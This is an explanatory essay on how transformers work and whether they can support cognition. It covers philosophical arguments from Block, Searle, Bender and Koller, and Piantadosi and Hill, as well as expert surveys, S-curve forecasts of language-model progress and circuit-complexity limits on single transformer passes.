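# Can Transformers Think, and Is Language Model Progress Levelling Off?

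## What is a transformer, and what two claims are made about it?

A transformer is a neural network that passes a sequence, usually text, through a fixed stack of layers. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2017 for machine translation, and it now underlies ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and nearly every other large language model. A language model is a program that computes, for any stretch of text, the probability of each possible next piece. Repeating that computation produces essays, proofs and working software.

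People who study these systems disagree about whether a transformer can support real cognition at all and whether progress in language models follows an S-curve that is now flattening. The two questions often appear in the same article, and readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

### One sentence, layer by layer

To process the unfinished sentence "The dogs behind the gate", software first splits it into tokens, the words or parts of words in the model's vocabulary. Each of these five words is one token, but a rare word would break into several. The model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand) for each token and mixes in information about word order.

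The vectors enter the first layer, which has two parts. Attention comes first, and its job is to move information between positions. For each token the layer computes three new vectors, called a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the token's vector by three matrices of learned numbers. To update "gate", the layer compares the query of "gate" with the key of every token up to and including "gate". Each comparison gives a score s. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive proportions that add up to 1, and the layer sums the values v in those proportions:

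output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₅v₅, where aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s₅))

Suppose the five scores are 0, 3, 1, 0 and 1. The proportions are then about 0.04, 0.73, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.10, so nearly three quarters of what arrives at "gate" comes from "dogs". This helps because the next word has to agree with the plural "dogs", not the nearer, singular "gate". A real layer runs many such comparisons in parallel, each with its own matrices.

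The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, pushes most negative results to zero or close to it, and multiplies by another matrix. The layer adds the output of both parts to its starting vector and passes the sum to the next layer, which has the same structure but different numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 96 layers.

After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary against the vector at the final position, and softmax again turns the scores into probabilities. "Are" might get 0.30, "bark" 0.25 and "is" 0.01. A sampling procedure picks one, say "bark", and adds it to the text. The computation then runs again on the resulting six tokens.

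Most of the later arguments depend on two features of this design. The stack has a fixed number of layers, so the model performs the same number of sequential steps before producing the next token, whether the question is hard or easy. The learned numbers, called weights, normally do not change during use, so whatever a model picks up from a user lasts only while it stays in the text the model is processing.

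heise online's *On the limits of large language models and the unattainability of AGI* bases its case against transformer minds on both features. It argues that brains keep adapting their connections while a model's weights stay fixed, and that human thought loops back on itself while information in a transformer flows one way. Both points need qualifying. Information does flow one way within a single pass, but each new token goes back in at the bottom of the stack, so later passes build on earlier output. The weights are fixed, but the model computes its attention proportions afresh for every input, which is why it can use a made-up word correctly one sentence after a user defines it. The narrower objection that remains is that information can return from the top of the stack to the bottom only through written tokens, and nothing learned that way outlasts the text.

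### Where the weights come from

The weights start out random. In pretraining, the model computes probabilities for the next token at each position in a very large body of text, and a training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained to act as an assistant.

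Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make rewarded attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, a second model that imitates people's preferences, or an automatic check, such as comparing the answer with a known one or running software tests. With an automatic check, nobody has to write an example answer for the model to copy.

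A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer and can read back. Each token takes one more pass through the layers, so a thousand-token chain gives the model a thousand more passes before it answers. Reasoning models are models that developers have trained, by reinforcement learning, to use long chains of thought. They shift resources towards inference compute, the computation used to run a model after training.

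Tool use also works through text. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a piece of code, and a surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the text.

These additions make the word "transformer" ambiguous. It can mean a single pass through the layers, a model with a long chain of thought, or a model with a code interpreter. A proof that a single pass cannot do something may not apply to the other two.

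### Log-perplexity

Pretraining needs a score, and the usual one is log-perplexity, also called the loss. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Suppose the dog sentence continues "bark at every stranger", and the model gave those four words probabilities of 1/4, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4. The negative logarithms are 1.39, 0.69, 2.08 and 1.39, and their average, the loss, is 1.39. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave "every" a probability of 1/4 would lower the loss to 1.21 and the perplexity to about 3.4.

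The loss cannot fall to zero on real text, because nobody can know for certain what a writer will put next. It also measures only prediction. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that loss falls along smooth curves, now called scaling laws, as models, data and computation grow. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, objected in a 2022 essay and again in Fortune (2025) that the measures that had scaled did not capture genuine comprehension. He is right that a loss figure alone does not settle what a model can do, but it also doesn't show that comprehension stayed the same while the loss fell.

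### The S-curve

An S-curve is growth that starts out exponential, is fastest at a midpoint and then flattens. The standard formula is the logistic function:

f(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here t is time and K is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. The rate r sets how steep the curve is. Early on, the quantity multiplies by about e^r in each unit of time. The inflection point t₀ is when growth is fastest and the curve is at half of K.

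With K = 100, r = 1 and t₀ = 5 years, the curve is at 0.7 at the start, 1.8 after one year and 4.7 after two. It reaches 50 at year five. It gains 23 points over the next year, but only about 7 between years seven and eight.

People often confuse the S-curve with "diminishing returns", which is a looser idea. It means that each extra unit of input, such as money or computing power, produces less improvement than the one before. Progress over time can still stay steady or even speed up if the inputs grow fast enough.

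### The two claims

The architecture claim is that a transformer cannot support real cognition, however large it is and however it is trained. One transformer with real cognition would refute it, but the failures of today's models do not prove it, since a larger or better-trained one might succeed. Whether the claim is true also depends heavily on what "real cognition" means, which philosophers and psychologists do not agree on.

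The levelling claim is that *progress in language models follows an S-curve over time and has reached the part where gains shrink.* Testing it requires measuring a stated quantity over time, and the answer may differ between quantities such as pretraining loss and the length of task a model can finish.

Some published arguments do not fit these statements neatly. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that current and foreseeable generative models cannot reach general intelligence because they carry "anthropogenic debt". He argues that people supply the well-structured problems, the architecture and the training data, leaving the model only simple computation. Much of this reasoning is about the division of labour between people and models, although the conclusion resembles the architecture claim. If models came to pose their own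 problems, that part of the objection would weaken even if their layers stayed the same.

Neither claim implies the other, and all four combinations make sense.

Marcus comes close to holding both: no genuine comprehension, and a scaling trend that, in his words, "couldn't last forever".

Someone could instead deny that transformers think and still expect progress to continue. The classic illustration is the philosopher John Searle's, from 1980, of a man who gives perfect answers in Chinese by following a rulebook but understands none of it. The rulebook could still get better every year. Scott Alexander does not deny that language models think, but his forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* does not depend on it. He expects that if scaling stopped producing gains, the labs would spend a few months trying alternatives they already have, and progress would resume from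 where it stopped. He therefore extrapolates from current scaling whether or not language models reach general intelligence, since AI could keep advancing on this view even if transformers could not get there.

It is just as coherent to hold that transformers think and that their progress is levelling off. Human beings think, and their skills still level off with practice. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left in 2024, comes closest to holding this position. He argued in a 2023 interview that predicting the next token well requires understanding the reality behind the text. In November 2024, as Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?* recounts, he told Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling and that an age of discovery had returned. However, he was describing the end of one method, and he expected new ones.

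Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, rejects both claims. He has said that language models do understand, and he expects AI to overtake people. Other scientists think transformers could one day reach human-level cognition, according to a Live Science article on a February 2026 review that described the models as inherently prone to reasoning failures. These scientists point to results on tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts.

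### How expert opinion divides

The best-known poll was about a related question. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, surveyed its community for AAAI (2025), a study of the field's future published that March. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across the full range of intellectual work.

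People have long cited that figure in arguments about language models, but it supports less than they claim. Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied systems, so the 76% may rest on far fewer than 475 people. The question also covered all current AI approaches, not just transformers, and it concerned AGI, whereas a system could think without being AGI. Respondents could also doubt that scaling will reach AGI without expecting progress to slow soon.

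Other answers relate more directly to the architecture claim. AAAI found that 61.8% of respondents thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic, as AI was before neural networks took over. According to The Decoder, the study's panel of 24 researchers also identified gaps, including long-term planning, a structured memory for episodes and continuous learning. The gap in continuous learning exists because a model's weights do not change in use.

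These are researchers' views from between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Reasoning models were new then, and the press was reporting, as Understanding AI described, that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were struggling to get the expected gains from larger models.

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a new panel of experts to assess the field every five years, and its third report came out on 10 November 2026. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the panel's first takeaway is that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is now running into limits of data and compute, which shifts the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that new high-quality data is running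 short, that computation for frontier models is too expensive, and that the panel expects the next phase of progress to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

The panel's claim is a good deal weaker than the levelling claim, although the headline about running out of road makes the two sound alike. The panel describes one source of progress tightening and others taking over. Its final takeaway, in Smith's list, is that the pace since 2021 has been unprecedented and that, if it holds, the next five years should bring as many surprises as the last five. The panel is also not wholly separate from the AAAI panel. Its chair, Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, sat on both, and another member, Peter Norvig, contributed to the AAAI chapter on AGI.

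Wooldridge presented the report at Stanford a week later. According to the announcement, Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the presentation would review the 2021 panel's predictions and why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go.

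## What would count as cognition?

People use the word "cognition" for at least four things.

The least demanding sense of "cognition" is behavioural, and a system counts if it converses and solves problems as a thinking person would. A stricter sense requires internal states that represent how things are and that drive inference. In this sense, it matters why a model predicts that a dropped vase will break. The model might have internal states that represent the vase, its fragility and its fall, or it might only reflect how sentences about dropped vases usually end. Other people require grounded meaning, a link between words and the things they are about, usually through perception and action. Still others use the word to mean consciousness, or having experiences.

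People no longer disagree much about how machines behave, at least in conversation. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, then tries to tell which is which. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that in a March 2025 experiment judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the real person.

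Consciousness is a separate question from cognition, though people often confuse the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that someone could hold that running a program creates understanding but not consciousness, or that a sophisticated robot might be as conscious as a dog yet understand no language. The dispute over transformers is about internal states and grounded meaning.

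### A machine that looks up every reply

The clearest argument against a purely behavioural definition comes from the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block starts from a generous version of the Turing test, which defines intelligence as the ability to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. He then describes a machine that meets the definition.

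English has a finite number of words, and people can type only a limited amount in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A vast team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party's lines make sense, perhaps by asking what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second line. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.

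This machine would pass any one-hour test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it prints a clever pun, a programmer thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. If the machine has the capacity but lacks intelligence, the capacity is not enough for intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its replies.

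The obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. Block takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows a hundred per conversation. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his target is a claim about what intelligence *is*. That answer works against a definition, but it also means that the example tells us little about actual language models. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, which could not hold any meaningful fraction of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. If a model of that kind replies sensibly to sentences nobody has written before, it must be using something more general than a list.

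In the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher of physics Tim Maudlin instead argues that language models prove an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being bigger than the visible universe. But this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which the lookup table cannot establish. Block accepts that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own. He says his table lacks a certain "richness" of processing, but admits he cannot say exactly what that richness is.

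The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that intelligence exists to avoid an exponential explosion of search. Some defenders of the behavioural view might therefore count sensible replies as intelligent only when a system produces them without such an explosion. Block replies that this concedes his point, since it is a condition on what happens inside the system. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami disagrees with Block and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

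### The Chinese room

Block leaves open that a machine with the right internal processing could think. Searle closes that door for anything that works purely by running a program. His man with the Chinese rulebook, whom he imagines locked in a room, supports the second premise of a short argument:

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding, then any system that runs a program for Chinese thereby comes to understand Chinese.
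2. A person could run that program by hand without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So running the right program is not enough.

The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a larger system. The whole system, including the rulebook and notes, understands Chinese even though he does not, much as a brain understands English although no single neuron does. Searle responded that the man could memorise everything and leave the room. He would then be the entire system and still not understand Chinese.

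The best reply is a refinement that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the virtual mind reply. The philosopher David Cole imagines people outside the room asking ordinary questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers will reflect memories, opinions and a personality that come from the program and its database, not from Searle. If running the program produces any understanding, it belongs to that character, so Searle's own ignorance of Chinese is no evidence either way. This does not prove that anyone in the room understands Chinese, but it shows that "nothing understands" does not follow from "the man doesn't understand", as Searle's argument requires.

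Searle also considered giving the computer a robot body with cameras. He argued that the cameras' output would reach the man only as more symbols, which would not help him understand. He argued that a program copying every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain would not produce understanding either. Searle thought it obvious that no understanding would result if the man operated a set of water pipes connected in the same way as the neurons.

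This last case shows that the argument is not specific to transformers. If Searle is right, even a perfect neuron-by-neuron simulation of a person would lack understanding, and so would any successor to the transformer that runs on a digital computer. Critics therefore cannot use the Chinese room to argue that a better architecture would succeed where transformers fail.

### An octopus on the line

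Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who are both computational linguists, made an argument aimed at language models in particular. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), begin with definitions. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation M between expressions e and the communicative intents i that people use them to evoke:

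M ⊆ E × I

One pair in M might consist of the words "Open the window!" (e) and the wish to have a certain window open (i). Understanding means recovering i from e. A model trained only on text gets many e's but never an i, so, they argue, it has no signal from which to learn the relation between them.

Their illustration has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging telegraph messages by undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place, and it handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only offer something like "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that. Later, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make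 a weapon. The octopus does not know what a bear or a stick is and cannot give useful advice. OpenAI's GPT-2 produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea to continue.

In a second example, they imagine a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub but has never seen a program run, and they ask it for a program's output. They say the test is unfair because the training data doesn't include what the code does, and that this is their point.

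Bender and Koller's argument is narrower than its reputation because it concerns training data, not the transformer. They define a language model as any system trained *only* to predict strings, whatever its design. They accept that a learner with photographs or records of interaction could pick up some meaning, and that software tests, which pair a program's inputs with its outputs, would partly ground Java. Many current models train on images as well as text, and developers reward them for code that runs and passes its tests, so these models have had some of the grounding that the octopus lacked.

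### Meaning from relations among concepts

Other critics do not accept that the octopus understands nothing. Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist, and Felix Hill, then at DeepMind, object that the octopus story assumes words get their meaning from the objects they refer to. Their 2022 paper, *Meaning without reference in large language models*, lists cases where this assumption fails. "Justice" has no object to point at. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although nobody has ever seen one, and "perpetual motion machine" although none can exist. "Morning star" and "evening star" refer to the same planet, and people once used them without knowing that.

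Their favourite example is the postage stamp. A stamp could be made of glass, exist only online, or be a scent that intelligent ants leave on their letters. People would recognise all of these as stamps, so their concept of a stamp cannot be a store of past examples. They know, roughly, that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. The concept gets its content from its links to payment, letters and delivery, a view philosophers call conceptual role theory.

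If the theory is right, text can teach a good deal of meaning, because people's concepts shaped the text. Bender and Koller describe language as a projection of people's intents into words, and Piantadosi and Hill call text a projection of how people use concepts. Bender and Koller think a learner has no hope of recovering those intents from form alone, but Piantadosi and Hill point out that mathematicians can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a many-dimensional system from measurements of a single variable over time.

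They also cite experiments. In one, a model trained on text had recovered key features of how colours relate to each other. In another, a few examples linking words to real colours or directions were enough for a model to match its whole system of such words to the world. An octopus that learned this way would still need someone to show it a few things, such as a coconut, but perhaps not everything it has words for.

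Bender and Koller had considered a version of this reply. They said that a network's internal representations capture similarities between words, which only weakly reflect meaning, and they cited the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone. The example is strong evidence that such a learner would struggle to know which thing in the world a word refers to. It is weaker as an argument about inference, because someone who had learned all the definitions could still work out that a stamp has to be paid for. Piantadosi and Hill grant that the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut". They compare it to people who used the word "water" for centuries without knowing about H₂O, and who surely meant something by it.

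Their view also answers a more common objection, made by heise online, that training on the next token "optimizes for statistical correlation rather than causal understanding". The training objective determines which outputs count as good, but not which internal mechanism produces them. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that nobody can infer a system's meanings from its architecture, data or objective. To find them, someone has to examine how its internal states relate to each other.

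### Stochastic parrots

The best-known phrase in this debate, "stochastic parrot", comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, much of which is about the costs and social harms of large models. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. A stochastic parrot strings words together according to how often they have gone together before, without reference to what they mean. The critics argue that a language model lacks intention as well as what the octopus lacked. A model trained to continue sequences has no access to the purposes of the people who wrote them, and, the critics say, it has no purpose of its own when it produces a sentence.

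Piantadosi and Hill reply by distinguishing two senses of intention. In the first, a speaker intends a meaning when the words come from an internal state that represents it, and a language model turns internal states into words at every step. In the second, a speaker intends to achieve something. Piantadosi and Hill thought that large models probably plan implicitly, though in a less developed way than people do. The claim about planning was a guess in 2022, and only evidence from inside the models could confirm it.

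The "parrot" label also covers a stronger claim, that models only recombine their training data and so must fail on new problems. This claim can be tested and is separate from the one about intention. If a model solved new problems, that would count against the stronger claim, but it would not by itself show that the model meant anything.

### Mary loves John

The objections so far concern programs in general or training on text, but in 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn objected to the structure of neural networks. They started by observing that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" also seems able to think "Mary loves John", a property they called systematicity.

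In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn used a "language of thought" to explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. On their account, the mind has symbols for John, Mary and loving, and rules for combining them, and both thoughts use the same symbols and rules. The meaning of the whole depends on its parts and their arrangement. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* points out that the content of "Mary loves John" depends on the content of "loves" but not on that of "neighbor".

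A neural network does not guarantee this. An engineer could wire one with a unit for "John loves Mary" and nothing for "Mary loves John". The engineer could also build symbols and rules out of network units, but then the symbols and rules would explain the systematicity, and the network would only implement them.

For decades networks did badly on tests of this kind. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) then tested people and a transformer on the same task. Twenty-five people learned an invented language in which words stand for coloured circles. If "dax" means a red circle, "dax fep" means three red circles and "zup" means a yellow circle, a systematic learner will work out that "zup fep" means three yellow circles without ever having seen the phrase. The participants studied 14 examples and then answered 10 new instructions,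 and 80.7% of their answers were exactly right. Many of their mistakes followed a pattern, such as giving every word one circle.

Lake and Baroni gave a standard transformer a long series of such puzzles, each with a new, randomly generated grammar. To do well across the series, the model had to learn to work out meanings from a few examples and combine them. They then froze the weights and gave the model the same test people had taken. When they sampled its answers, 82.4% were systematic. On answers longer than any in the examples, it scored 77.8%, against 72.5% for people. When they took its single best answer to each question, it made no mistakes.

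The figures come from the most systematic of ten training runs. Lake and Baroni also mixed human-style errors into the training data at roughly the human rate, so the similar scores are partly by design. The comparison with an ordinary transformer that had not trained on the series of puzzles matters more for the architecture claim. That transformer was far worse at predicting people's answers. It had the same architecture but different training, so the architecture was not what limited it.

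Some critics are not persuaded by results that depend on changing the training data. *Neuro-symbolic NLP*, a survey of systems that combine networks with explicit rules, says this method "sidesteps rather than solves the actual architectural problem". It cites a rule-learning program that needed 14 examples to get every item right on SCAN, a test that turns commands such as "jump twice" into actions. The neural baseline needed nearly 17,000. That is a good reason to think transformers learn such rules inefficiently, but it doesn't show that they cannot have them, as the claim about architecture implies.

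*Explainability Through Systematicity* points out that Fodor did more than predict that networks would struggle. He also argued that the systematicity of human thought is evidence that thought has a language-like structure. A network that has learned to be systematic doesn't refute this argument, which is about people, because it doesn't explain why human minds are systematic.

It also matters whether ordinary language models pick up the skill without special training. According to James Devitt of New York University, both the people and the specially trained network beat ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the task in 2023. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks* reports that large models trained on plain text do develop the ability to combine new pieces from examples in the prompt, though its explanation of why is more tentative.

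### Where people stand now

Bender has not softened her position. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines" and treat claims that machines understand as part of the industry's sales pitch.

At the other end are four professors at UC San Diego, two of them philosophers. In a Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that "by reasonable standards" it does. Eddy Keming Chen summed up the case to Johnson: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". They sort the evidence into three tiers, from lowest to highest: ordinary conversation; expert work, such as gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. They hold that leading models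 have met the first two.

Their method is openly behavioural. In a passage quoted by Daily Nous, they write that when we judge other people, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding". They even define a world model by what a system can do, saying that having one "requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". They answer the objection that models start nothing on their own by saying that an oracle which spoke only when asked could still be intelligent.

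Maudlin has a good objection to this. We do not look inside other people's heads, but we know they have brains like ours, which supports the inference from what they say to what they think. We lack that support with a computer, so the same behaviour is weaker evidence of thought. It is still evidence, and it gets stronger as success on the tasks becomes harder to explain by memory alone. Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed an inconsistency. The comment defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but then calls it human-centred bias to count tasks that need a body.

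Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a middle position. In an interview with Nature when reasoning models were fairly new, he called what they do "a form of reasoning" but added that this "doesn't mean it's the same as how humans reason". The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models …* also reports his view that pretraining gives a model a kind of world model, which reinforcement learning then builds on. Pachocki works for a company that sells these systems, but his claim is more modest than that of the San Diego professors, who don't work for such a company.

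### What evidence each view would accept

No test result could change Searle's view, because his Chinese room passes every test by stipulation. A description of a program's internal workings wouldn't change it either, since he would see only more symbols. A theory of how brains produce understanding might bear on his view if it showed whether a computer could have the same causal powers.

Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". A text-only model that reliably gave workable advice about unfamiliar physical situations should count against them. However, when they discuss models that learn to translate from unpaired texts, they say that full success would seem to contradict their conclusion, then suggest that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Interpreting every success this way would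 make their prediction true by definition. The strong form of the parrot claim is easier to check, using problems whose solutions cannot have been in the training data.

Chen and colleagues would accept performance across many fields as evidence of cognition, so they should also accept failure as evidence against it. Since they don't require perfection, the failures would have to be broad and of a kind that competent people do not make.

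Block's question and Piantadosi and Hill's both require researchers to examine a model's internal workings. Block asks whether the replies come from something like stored answers or from general methods. Piantadosi and Hill call their question empirical. It would count against their view if a model's internal states were not related to each other as the corresponding concepts are, or if those relations had no effect on the model's later output. Anyone can test part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge by looking for models that can handle a sentence such as "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John".

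Testing Pachocki's claim requires comparing how people and models reach an answer, and Lake and Baroni show one way to do it. They compared how difficult each instruction was for people and for their transformer. The two rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79 over ten items. The mistakes matched less closely. Giving each word its own circle accounted for 56% of the transformer's errors but only 24% of people's.

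## What can a transformer compute?

Some critics of transformers think mathematics already settles the architecture claim. They cite limits on *expressive power*, the set of problems a network could solve with the right weights, whether or not training would find those weights. Such a limit would strongly support the claim, since more data and better training could not remove it. Researchers have proved several of these limits, but most of the proofs cover only a single pass through the layers.

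### Five cups and a ball

Suppose a performer lines up five cups and hides a ball under the one in position 3. She then swaps the cups in positions 2 and 3, then 1 and 5, 2 and 4, 4 and 5, and finally 1 and 3. Someone following each swap can track the ball to position 2, then 4, then 5, where it stays.

A transformer that has to name the position in its next token gets the whole list of swaps at once and has only its layers to work out the answer. It can easily handle five swaps. A person watching a million swaps takes a million steps, one after another, but GPT-3 had only 96 layers, so the model needs a shortcut to track that many.

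There is a partial shortcut, because two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement of the five positions. Only 5! = 120 rearrangements exist, so a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries can give the result of combining any two. Given 1,024 swaps, a machine can combine neighbours in pairs at the same time, which leaves 512 rearrangements. Another round leaves 256, and after ten rounds one rearrangement remains, which gives the ball's position. The number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of the number of swaps, so it grows very slowly as swaps are added, but a finished model has a fixed number of layers.

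With two cups there is a complete shortcut, because the ball's position depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Tasks with three or four cups also break down into a few rounds of counting, but tasks with five do not. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that the five-object problem also arises in following a chess game, evaluating Python code, and tracking who holds which coin after a series of trades. The wording of the task matters, as the proof for chess assumes that each move is written only as the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches.

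### Circuits of fixed depth

Complexity theorists make the idea of a shortcut precise with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn input bits into an output bit. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. It measures how many steps must happen in sequence when everything else runs in parallel.

TC⁰ is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays fixed however long the input is, and whose number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The gates can take any number of inputs and can count, for instance by outputting 1 when at least half of their inputs are 1. NC¹ is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates take at most two inputs but whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. The pairing method shows that the cups problem is in NC¹. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹.

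In 1989 David Barrington proved that the five-object problem is complete for NC¹, meaning that a simple translation turns any problem in NC¹ into a question about rearranging five objects. If TC⁰ circuits could solve the five-object problem, they could solve every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that one pass of a log-precision transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. "Log-precision" means that for an input of n tokens, each number inside the model has a number of bits proportional to log n. For a million tokens, that is a small multiple of 20 bits, enough to point to any position in the text but not to store the whole text in one number. The proof converts each layer into a circuit of fixed depth. This is possible because attention mostly computes weighted averages, and counting gates can add up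 n short numbers at a fixed depth. A fixed number of layers then gives a fixed total depth. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰*, extended the result to precision far beyond what anyone would use in practice.

So if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot track the cups in one pass for every number of swaps, whatever its weights. Merrill and Sabharwal add that their result concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs and does not cover a model that reads back its own output. They attribute this limit more to parallelism than to attention. Transformers are practical to train at scale because they process all positions at once, and Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any equally parallel design will have similar limits.

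### Whether the two classes differ

Nearly all theorists believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but this still appears to be unproved as of December 2026. In their August survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) list as open even the question of whether TC⁰ equals P, a class that contains NC¹.

Since then AI systems have proved several famous results in complexity theory, so a source from August is not quite recent enough. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list from October, includes a proof of the long-open Unique Games Conjecture but no title about separating TC⁰ from NC¹. In November Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof does not provide a technique for separating the traditional classes. On 3 December he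 wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that "we have no real idea of why neural nets have the power they do".

Belief among theorists is decent evidence, but it was wrong recently. Many hardness results rested on the exponential-time hypothesis, the assumption that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes time exponential in its number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts that OpenAI announced a proof in October that the hypothesis is false. If TC⁰ and NC¹ were equal, the barrier to tracking cups in one pass would disappear, at least for transformers whose vectors can lengthen with the input. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that such transformers can solve every problem in TC⁰.

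### Limits that need no conjecture

Other results don't need the unproved assumption but apply to a narrower setting. Hahn (2020), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, studied problems as simple as the game with two cups. With "hard" attention, where each position attends only to the highest-scoring position, a fixed stack of layers cannot determine whether the number of swaps is odd or even on long inputs. With the softmax attention used in real models, changing one of n tokens shifts the final output by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/n. But one extra swap reverses the correct answer, so the probabilities of the two answers must get closer as the list grows. The model could still favour the right answer, but only slightly.

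Hahn also showed that self-attention cannot in general imitate a stack, the kind of memory that handles nested clauses. He compares this with theories of human reading in which people retrieve stored chunks of a sentence much as attention does. Those theories correctly predict that people struggle with sentences like "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died".

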